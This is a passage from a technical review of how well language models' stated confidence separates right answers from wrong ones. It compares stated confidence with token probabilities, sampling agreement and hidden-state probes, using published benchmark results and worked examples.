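Like model B, a model that always states about 98% will seem calibrated on any test where it gets about 98% right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol a quiz on reading charts, where its stated confidence averaged 97.9% and its accuracy was 97.1%. On questions about a folder of financial documents, it stated between 90% and 100% for all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, but got 82.9% right. That accuracy is approximate because Sánchez's audit found faults in the automatic grading of the document answers. The model's confidence hardly changed between the two tests, so its good calibration on the chart quiz came from the easy questions.

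Two signals with very different discrimination can also look alike on a reliability diagram. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that accepts images, to identify the food in 100 photographs by choosing from four names. Ferdous then repeated the test with six kinds of image damage at three levels of severity. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout.

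On the undamaged photographs, the diagrams for stated confidence and average token probability looked the same. Both signals were high and the model was 99% accurate, so all the points were near the top right corner. But the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for average token probability.

This example is less secure than it looks, because 99% accuracy on 100 photographs means one wrong answer. AUROC is then just the share of right answers with higher confidence than that single error, and a worthless signal would score 0.92 or more about 8% of the time. Ferdous gives a bootstrap interval of 0.86 to 0.97, but resampling can only redraw the same error, so the interval is far too narrow. The damaged photographs provide better evidence:

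| Photographs | Wrong answers, of about 100 | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability did much better in the four middle rows, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the same photographs recur. It lost its advantage in severe low light, where the model was mostly guessing. Average token probability fell by only 0.06 there, while accuracy fell by 0.77.

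Ferdous also fitted a temperature on undamaged photographs. It turned a stated confidence of 0.90 into about 0.99, which matched the accuracy on those photographs and so reduced ECE from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the same temperature raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

### Three ways of asking the same models

Ghosh and colleagues made the fullest comparison of stated confidence with other signals in small models, and fixed their hypotheses and pass marks in advance. They tested four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the base version of the largest. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets: facts about popular subjects, facts about obscure ones, SimpleQA, grade-school arithmetic, and easier and harder mathematics problems. There were 15,000 model-question pairs in total.

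They asked the model for its confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0.

Of the 15,000 stated numbers, 13,121 (87%) were 90 or higher. If the three formats measured the same thing, they should rank the questions in a similar order, and Ghosh and colleagues had required rank correlations of at least 0.60. They found 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the choice to answer, and −0.07 between numbers and the choice to answer. This is probably partly because so many numbers were between 90 and 100 that small and perhaps arbitrary differences decided much of their ranking.

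The model's decisions to answer or pass were also inconsistent with its stated confidence. With a chance p of being right, answering gains p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 2/3. A model acting on a 90% chance would always answer. But the model passed in 26.8% of the cases where it had stated 90 or more, about 3,500 in all.

The passes show that the two reports disagree, but they don't show that the choice was better informed. On the 842 test questions with all the signals available, accuracy was only 28%. Answering every question would have lost an average of 1.16 points per question, so even passing at random would have improved the score. The choice was better informed only if the model passed more often on questions it would have got wrong.

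Ghosh and colleagues compared calibration and resolution on the same 842 questions. The probe read the hidden states before the model began to answer, and they measured sampling agreement across ten answers per question.

| Signal | ECE | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (five labels) | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
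| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE but the highest (worst) Brier score. Sampling agreement had about twice the ECE but also twice the resolution, and its gain in resolution was five times its loss in calibration.

The low ECE doesn't mean that the models' own numbers were accurate, because the table uses the labels, not the saturated numbers, and Ghosh and colleagues had first recalibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and question set. In nine of the ten combinations that supplied these questions, the recalibrated confidence never exceeded 0.50.

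Some of the 0.032 may come from the evaluator's grouping and not from the labels, as with separate mappings for each topic. All three signals benefit from the grouping, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the absolute values.

The comparison with the probes is complicated because Ghosh and colleagues trained them to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, not whether its answer was right. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in the question. At the earliest layer where a probe worked, it did not outperform this classifier in 12 of 24 combinations, including 9 of the 11 that tested factual recall. The early signal may therefore reflect the wording of the question. At their best layers, all 24 probes scored higher than the bag-of-words classifier, though choosing the best of 21 layers on the same data favours the probes.

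All the models belong to one family, and each combination had only 100 test questions. The study also can't show whether post-training made the models' reports less informative, because the base model used almost only the two extreme labels.

### Trying another channel

When a model's stated confidence barely varies, an evaluator can compute the AUROC of a different signal on the same answers. If that signal separates right answers from wrong ones, the model isn't genuinely ignorant.

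Three of the models in the saturation study also appear in Cacioli's study of token probability, which also used trivia questions. The AUROC of token probability was 0.83 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, 0.79 for Mistral 7B and 0.76 for Gemma 2 9B. No stated confidence in the saturation study had an AUROC above 0.68. The two studies used different questions and settings, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but these models look more like model C than model D because their token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated numbers did.

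Token probability and agreement among samples aren't always better measures than stated confidence. In the classification tasks of Merdjanovska and colleagues, the average AUROC was 0.66 for stated confidence, 0.62 for token probability and 0.57 for agreement among four samples. With so few samples, agreement takes only a few values, so many answers tie, and how ties are handled can change the result.

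Merdjanovska and colleagues show this with a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Of the five methods they compared, sampling agreement had the largest area under the curve when they drew straight lines between the available thresholds, and the smallest when they drew steps. They recommend steps because no threshold exists between two adjacent values. However, a user could reach intermediate points by rejecting tied answers at random.

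Giving a model the choice to answer or pass can measure its confidence without token probabilities or repeated samples. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and passing scores 0, answering has a higher expected score than passing when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Each penalty sets a different threshold, so the model's choices under several penalties can rank its answers by confidence even when its stated numbers barely vary.

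Suppose model C used its internal signal to decide which questions to answer. With a penalty of 2 points per wrong answer, it should answer only when its chance of being correct is above 2/3. C would therefore answer only the 400 questions in its best group and score 360 − 2 × 40 = 280 points, whereas answering all 1,000 would score 600 − 2 × 400 = −200. It would answer 60% of the questions it gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong.

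For a signal with two values, AUROC is (1 + the difference between these shares)/2, here (1 + 0.6 − 0.1)/2 = 0.75. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the threshold to 1/3, and C would then answer the middle group too. Combining C's choices under the two penalties separates all three groups and recovers the full AUROC of 0.80. Model D has nothing to base its choices on, so its AUROC would stay at 0.5.

This test works only if the model responds to the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as penalties rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites several studies in which how the prompt offered the option to abstain mattered more than the stakes. So a model that always answers may lack information about its own reliability, or it may not be responding to the penalty.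 If a model abstains mainly on questions it would have answered wrongly, the result is much easier to interpret, because the model must have some information about its errors.

### Comparing models of unequal accuracy

AUROC depends partly on how easy the task is, so psychologists measure how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones relative to what their performance on the task would allow. Their standard measure for tasks with two possible answers is meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime").

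It builds on d′, a measure of task performance from signal detection theory. Suppose someone has to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, and that the evidence follows one bell curve for positive sentences and another, equally wide, for negative ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′:

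$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here the hit rate is the share of positive sentences the person calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences they call positive. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations. With rates of 84% and 16%, d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

In this picture, evidence far from the boundary between the two answers should produce high confidence, and evidence close to it should produce low confidence. An ideal observer, who bases confidence on all the evidence behind the answer, therefore has a predictable AUROC for each level of performance. With the boundary halfway between the peaks, the values are:

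| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

An AUROC of 0.80 is therefore the best possible at 84% accuracy but mediocre at 93%. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 when the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers and lower when they reflect only part of it.

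*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so each model's confidence was informative but did not reflect all of the evidence behind its answers.

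For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC changed from task to task along with d′, while the M-ratio did not change significantly. The two measures could also rank confidence differently. Mistral's confidence on speech and writing had a lower AUROC but a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek's on sentiment.

Most questions people ask chatbots don't have two fixed answers. Cacioli used the M-ratio on open-ended trivia, treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, but later withdrew the analysis. Without a separate two-way decision, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. The remaining variation reflected the shapes of the confidence distributions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* also restricts meta-d′ to tasks with two alternatives.

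Dai and Wang's M-ratios have the same problem. Because both quantities come from stated confidence, the ratios can't show how much of the available evidence the confidence used. They range from 0.62 to 0.92 on the usual scale and are higher when models rate themselves from 0 to 20. Meta-d′ on its own still measures discrimination at a chosen threshold, and it rose in every model Dai and Wang tested, for example from 1.84 to 1.92 in GPT-5.2.

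Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with the mutual information between confidence and correctness, divided by the entropy of correctness. This ratio is the logarithmic score's resolution divided by its uncertainty term, so model A would score 0.17/0.67, or about 0.25. The four models in the token-probability study scored from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base Llama 3.

The ranking was the same as with AUROC, and it matched how much each model gained from discarding the less confident half of its answers. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama 3 and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma 2. The measure works for any question format, but unlike meta-d′, it doesn't adjust for the evidence available on an easy or hard task.

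### Larger and newer models

Clustering near the top of the scale isn't confined to small models, as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-sol show. Poor discrimination is less general. The results of *ConfidenceBench* make this visible if each Brier score is set beside the score of a constant equal to the model's accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
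| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

A signal can beat the constant only if its resolution exceeds its miscalibration. Claude Opus 4.6 beat it by 0.079, or 43% of the uncertainty term, without recalibration. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than the constant. Its poor score could be due to a distorted scale, a lack of information or both.

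Results from other tests were less favourable. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports AUROCs on mathematics of 0.64 for GPT-5 mini, 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models' Brier scores (0.189, 0.309 and 0.137, respectively) were almost the same as their ECEs (0.181, 0.300 and 0.136). If a model always states 100% confidence, both measures equal its error rate. The close match therefore suggests that these models' stated confidence on mathematics was mostly at or near 100%.

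The advantage of sampling agreement may not carry over to larger models either. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, report an AUROC of 0.851 for the stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.6, against 0.749 for agreement among ten samples. Stated confidence also did better for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. Ghosh and colleagues found the reverse in much smaller models, so the best measure has to be determined for each model and task. Most commercial interfaces don't provide token probabilities, which often limits the choice.

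Strong models also make so few errors on standard tests that their discrimination is hard to measure. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919 on 108 questions but got only about six wrong. GPT-5.5 scored at the test's ceiling, so its AUROC could not be usefully estimated. At GPT-5's accuracy of 94.4%, an evaluator would need about 1,400 questions to collect 80 wrong answers, so a smaller set of harder questions is usually more practical.

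## Reading confidence from hidden states

Models C and D produce the same text, but an evaluator who can run them locally can tell them apart by training a probe on their hidden states.

### Building a correctness probe

For every token, each layer of the network computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The usual probe is a logistic regression on one of these lists, as in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026):

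$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function. The evaluator runs the model on questions with known answers and saves h for each one. Without changing the model, the evaluator then fits w and b so that p is high when the model's answer is right and low when it is wrong.

The evaluator has to choose which token and layer to probe. A probe on the last token of the question predicts whether the model will answer correctly before it has written anything, while a probe on a later token can also use the answer. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) detected errors better than earlier methods by probing the exact tokens that contain the answer, though its probes carried over only between tasks that needed similar skills. The best layer is hard to guess, so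 researchers usually fit a separate probe at each one. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this at several token positions, using 3,000 trivia questions.

The label can describe one answer or the whole question. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, the label for a single answer is 1 or 0, partly by luck. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, instead sampled 100 answers to each test question and used the share that were right as the label, which would be about 0.7 here. That label suits someone deciding which questions to give to a model. Someone who already has an answer needs a probe that can tell it apart from other answers to the same question.

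All the answers to a question must go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe could identify a question from training and reproduce how the model did on it. Closely related questions can cause the same problem. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) used logic problems with 30 underlying structures, so they trained each probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, because picking the best of many layers on the test data makes a probe look better than it is.

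### From hidden state to answer

The output layer converts the last layer's hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. If the only possible replies are YES and NO, the reply depends on one number, the difference between their logits:

$$m = \text{logit}_{\text{YES}} - \text{logit}_{\text{NO}} = u \cdot h$$

The weights u are a fixed part of the model. The probability of YES is σ(m), so the model replies YES when the margin m is positive and NO when it is negative.

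The margin is a fixed function of the hidden state, and the reply is a fixed function of the margin, so neither step can add information about correctness. Anyone who can predict correctness from the reply could make the same predictions from the margin or the hidden state by computing the reply first. The best predictor based on the hidden state is therefore at least as good as the best one based on the margin, under any proper score. In Bröcker's terms, the hidden state is sufficient for the margin, and the margin is sufficient for the reply.

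In model C, for example, resolution falls from 0.072 in the hidden states to zero in the stated confidence.

The argument applies to the best possible predictor, though. A real probe has to learn its weights from limited data, so it can do worse than the margin, which needs no training. The argument also covers only the final hidden state at the token where the model replies. Later layers also use the states of other tokens, so a single middle-layer state doesn't fully determine the margin.

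The argument is also consistent with a probe's AUROC rising from layer to layer. The text of a logic problem determines whether a conclusion follows, but a linear probe can't solve the problem from the words. The model's layers do part of the computation needed to solve it. In a small model that Villuri and colleagues tested, the probe's AUROC was at most 0.60 through layer 4 and reached about 0.95 by layer 16.

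A model may write an answer or a page of reasoning before it states its confidence, and every new token brings more computation. A confidence stated after reasoning can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones better than a probe on the question alone. Stated confidence and token probability can also carry different information. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that stated confidence helped to predict when four models would decline to answer, even after accounting for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

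### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 items had the true conclusion, and half had a false one that differed by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

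It also answered YES to 503 false conclusions that a program generated by fixed rules. Reversing the order of the options made no difference.

An answer of YES is right exactly when the conclusion is valid, so the margin can serve as the model's confidence in its answer. The margin's AUROC was 0.887, so the output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well. However, every margin was on the YES side of zero, and the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The probe had an AUROC of 0.964 (95% interval 0.950 to 0.976).

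A single new threshold, fitted on 29 structures and tested on the thirtieth, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The fitted value was 2.93, which means the model should have answered YES only when it gave YES a probability above about 95%. As with model A, temperature scaling could not have made this correction.

Correcting the threshold doesn't require labelled items. Because half of the conclusions were valid, Villuri and colleagues also tried setting the threshold at the median margin, and accuracy was again 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 82%, while AUROC barely changed (0.880 before and 0.893 after, on a slightly smaller set of items). Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, more than any threshold on the original margin could achieve.

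Larger models in the same family had much less to repair:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, only YES or NO allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's free replies were less accurate because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to about 0.01, so nearly all the information the probe used was already in the output probabilities.

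The threshold problem varied with the wording of the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). Within each model, the margin's AUROC varied far less than accuracy did. The 0.6B base model already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so the problem didn't originate in preference training.

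A probe can reach a high AUROC even if the model hasn't worked through the logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and left only the conclusion, a probe scored 0.817, against 0.962 with the premises. Many false conclusions were less plausible than the true ones, especially those with an added negation. When the false conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. That gap is better evidence that the hidden states reflected the relation between premises and conclusion.

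### Three ways to lose a signal

When a model's replies carry no information, Villuri and colleagues use the AUROCs of the margin and the probe to distinguish three cases:

- **Mis-set threshold:** the margin's AUROC is high, so a new threshold can repair the replies.
- **Signal missed by the readout:** the probe's AUROC is high but the margin's is near 0.5. The hidden states contain the information, but the output weights don't pick it up, and recovering it takes access to the hidden states.
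- **Signal absent:** both are near 0.5, and a linear probe finds nothing to recover.

They used a second task to check that the test could give a null result. In this task, an ant follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to judge whether a proposed final position is right. Every false position was the true endpoint of another item, so the position alone did not indicate whether the answer was right, and a probe given only the position scored 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time.

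| Task for the 0.6B model | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Maze, 2 to 3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Maze, 4 to 6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the longer paths, the probe found almost nothing. The instructions still determined the right answer, but the model hadn't computed it, at least not in a form that a linear probe could detect. On the shorter paths, both signals were weak but the probe was clearly better, so this is the closest case to a signal that the readout missed. On the logic task, the main problem was a mis-set threshold.

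One result fits none of the three cases. When Villuri and colleagues had the 4B model answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning it ranked the invalid conclusion above the valid one in nearly every pair. Reversing the sign of the margin would raise the AUROC to 0.97, so the information was present but attached to the wrong letters. Moving the threshold couldn't help, and accuracy stayed at about 50%, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that the information was there.

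### When the text of the answer is enough

The YES-or-NO format matters because written answers can contain visible signs that they are wrong. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusions themselves and trained probes to predict which were correct. For comparison, they trained a classifier on ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

Under keyword grading, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. Under stricter grading by two language models, the classifier scored 0.947 on the 4B model's answers and the probe only 0.818. Most failed answers were fragments or gave only half a conclusion, so the errors were visible in the text.

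Keyword grading also made the probes look more successful than they were. A keyword grade depends partly on the answer's wording, which hidden states encode, so a probe can learn to predict the grade without any information about correctness. The stricter grading cut the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. Before the model began its answer, four features of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted correctness better than any probe.

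The hidden states may still have contained information that these simple features missed. But the experiment couldn't show this, because a probe's success suggests hidden information only if the probe outperforms predictions made from the visible evidence.

### Probes for forecasting models

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models that predict news events. A typical question is which court will hold a certain hearing, and most prompts include a few retrieved news articles. The model reasons, gives a short answer and states a probability that the answer is right. The relevant information may be spread over a long stretch of reasoning, so the probes combined the hidden states of many tokens, for example by averaging them.

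| Model | AUROC: probe, stated | ECE: probe, stated |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756, 0.758 | 0.044, 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768, 0.669 | 0.054, 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783, 0.691 | 0.102, 0.255 |

The stated confidence of Eternis-Forecaster, which its developers had trained for forecasting, separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did. Below 50%, its stated confidence was nearly calibrated, but answers it rated at 75% were right only 44% of the time, and those it rated at 93% were right 70% of the time. This looks like a monotone distortion of the scale, and a mapping fitted to the stated confidence should remove most of it.

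The two signals may contain different information even if their AUROCs are equal, because each signal could rank different pairs of answers correctly. An evaluator could check by fitting a model to both signals and testing whether it predicts the correctness of new answers better than either signal alone.

For GLM-4.5-Air, a strictly increasing distortion can't explain the probe's advantage in AUROC, so the stated number seems to have lost information about which answers were right. The reasoning available to the probe sometimes already contained a probability, but without those cases the probe's advantage was still 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). The evidence that information was lost is weaker for GLM-4.7-Flash. Its reasoning often contained a draft answer, and removing those cases left only 423 answers and an advantage of 0.055 (−0.006 to 0.111).

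Much of this information may be about the question rather than the particular answer. For Eternis-Forecaster, a probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. Sarfati and colleagues found that the model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the answer, and about 30% when they didn't. A probe could do well just by detecting whether the articles seemed to contain an answer.

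### Giving stated confidence the same labels

The ECE comparison favours the probe because the probe's scale was fitted to labelled answers and the stated confidence was not. Fitting a logistic regression with an unpenalized constant term makes the average predicted probability equal the share of right answers in the training data. A fairer comparison would recalibrate the stated confidence on the same labelled questions used to train the probe.

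Sarfati and colleagues made a comparison of this kind on mathematics. They trained probes on one set of problems and tested them on 580 answers to harder competition problems. The model was a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained both to solve problems and to state calibrated confidence. The probe was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.143 against 0.125 for stated confidence after isotonic regression. (They give the difference as 0.040, which doesn't match these figures, so its exact size is unclear.) But the probe discriminated better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for token probability, the best alternative.

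Yang and colleagues ran the fairer comparison for three models on seven question sets. They asked each model how likely it was to answer a question correctly, then compared the stated confidence with the share of 100 sampled answers that were right. Their Brier score is the average squared gap between these two values, so a perfect score is 0. The table gives the score for the stated confidence, for the same confidence after isotonic regression, and for a probe on the last token of the question. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, MATH covers competition mathematics, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

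| Model | TriviaQA | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.272, 0.184, 0.110 | 0.063, 0.050, 0.037 | 0.267, 0.121, 0.107 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.246, 0.166, 0.116 | 0.098, 0.082, 0.047 | 0.272, 0.135, 0.157 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.120, 0.081, 0.103 | 0.019, 0.022, 0.022 | 0.107, 0.090, 0.146 |

For Olmo on TriviaQA, replacing stated confidence with the probe lowered the score by 0.162, but just recalibrating stated confidence lowered it by 0.088. A little over half of the probe's apparent advantage therefore came from correcting the scale of the stated confidence.

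The probe beat recalibrated stated confidence on all seven sets for Olmo and on five of seven for Qwen. For gpt-oss-20b, recalibrated confidence did better on six and tied on MATH. This doesn't contradict the argument that information can only fall, because the probe used the hidden state before the model had written anything, while the stated confidence could reflect everything the model computed afterwards.

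### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

If a model's hidden states contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence lacks, the network might represent accuracy and stated confidence separately. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for this in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one linear probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly across 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. For the Qwen2.5 base model, the best probes explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

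They then compared the two lists of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has an accurate internal estimate of its own accuracy but doesn't use it when it states its confidence. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) makes a similar argument about whether a mathematics problem is solvable. It found that one probe could predict whether the problem was solvable, and a separate probe could predict whether the model would call it solvable.

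But weights at right angles can still produce closely related predictions. Suppose a hidden state has only two values, and four questions give these:

| Question | First value (accuracy probe) | Second value (confidence probe) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The accuracy probe has weights (1, 0) and uses only the first value, while the confidence probe has weights (0, 1) and uses only the second. Their weight vectors are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0, but their predictions have a correlation of 0.8.

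In general, two probes with weights w and v have predictions with covariance

$$w^\top \Sigma\, v$$

where Σ contains the variances and covariances of the hidden values. Weights at right angles satisfy w·v = 0. That guarantees uncorrelated predictions when the hidden values are uncorrelated and vary equally, which is rarely true inside a network. A small cosine is also unsurprising in itself, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02.

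Miao and Ungar acknowledge this problem in an appendix and test for shared information more directly. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence, then looked for the most strongly correlated combinations of the leading five from each set. The highest correlation in any layer was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. When they removed all ten confidence directions from the hidden states, a probe still explained 72% to 96% as much of the variance in accuracy as before. These results support their conclusion much better than the cosine does and suggest that the two signals overlap only a little.

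They also report that the relationship depends on the prompt. They computed a confidence direction by taking the difference between the average hidden states of high-confidence and low-confidence cases, and computed an accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two directions was as high as +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, and as low as −0.63 when it also asked for a solution.

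Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem disrupts the model's assessment of its own confidence. However, they asked the model to give the rating first and the solution afterwards, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal may be real, but it more likely reflects the difference between the prompts. Also, a cosine between directions doesn't measure how strongly the two predictions are correlated.

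They tried to correct the model's stated confidence by using a probe to estimate its accuracy on each question, then adding a multiple of the confidence direction to the hidden states so that the model would state roughly that number. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. This shows that the direction controls what the model states. But they had trained and recalibrated the probe on labelled questions, and they didn't compare the result with recalibrated stated confidence. A user with access to the probe could also read its estimate directly, without changing the hidden states.

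### Ranking answers to the same question

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model's hidden states can identify the right answer to a question when its outputs can't. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by taking every pair of one right and one wrong answer to the same question and calculating the share of pairs, K, in which the right answer has the higher score. If K is higher with a score from the hidden states than with any score from the output probabilities, they say the model has *hidden knowledge*.

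One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The scores for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Answer | Right? | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
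| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight right-wrong pairs, and the probe ranks the right answer higher in all eight. Its probabilities are poorly scaled, though, since it gives the correct answer "Volvo" only 0.08. K depends only on order, as AUROC does, but it gives no credit for ties, unlike AUROC as usually defined. P(True) therefore gets no credit for scoring "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally.

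Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it hadn't appeared. The probe had a higher K than token probability, length-adjusted token probability and P(True) for every model and type of question. Its average advantage over the best of these three measures was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

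A mis-set threshold can't explain this gap, because adding a constant to all the scores wouldn't change their order. But some of the probe's advantage could come from its training on 2,000 labelled questions, since the three output scores had no training.

Unusually, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly. They paired each right answer with a wrong one to the same question, which they got by sampling with more randomness. They did this because a probe trained on whatever answers a model gives may learn to recognise familiar questions instead of right answers. Most of the right answers in such a training set come from questions familiar to the model, and most of the wrong ones come from unfamiliar questions.

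For about 9% of the test questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Sampling agreement would have missed this. The practical benefit was smaller, as choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% when choosing the answer with the highest token probability. Accuracy with the probe would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

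A high K doesn't guarantee useful confidence across questions. Suppose a score gives the right and wrong answers to one question 0.9 and 0.8, and those to another question 0.3 and 0.2. Both within-question pairs are in the right order, so K is 1. But the wrong answer to the first question scores higher than the right answer to the second, so AUROC over all four answers is 0.75. Conversely, a score that depends only on the question, like the confidence of the geography and chemistry model, may have an AUROC well above 0.5, but its K will be zero because every within-question pair is a tie.

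## What a probe's success or failure proves

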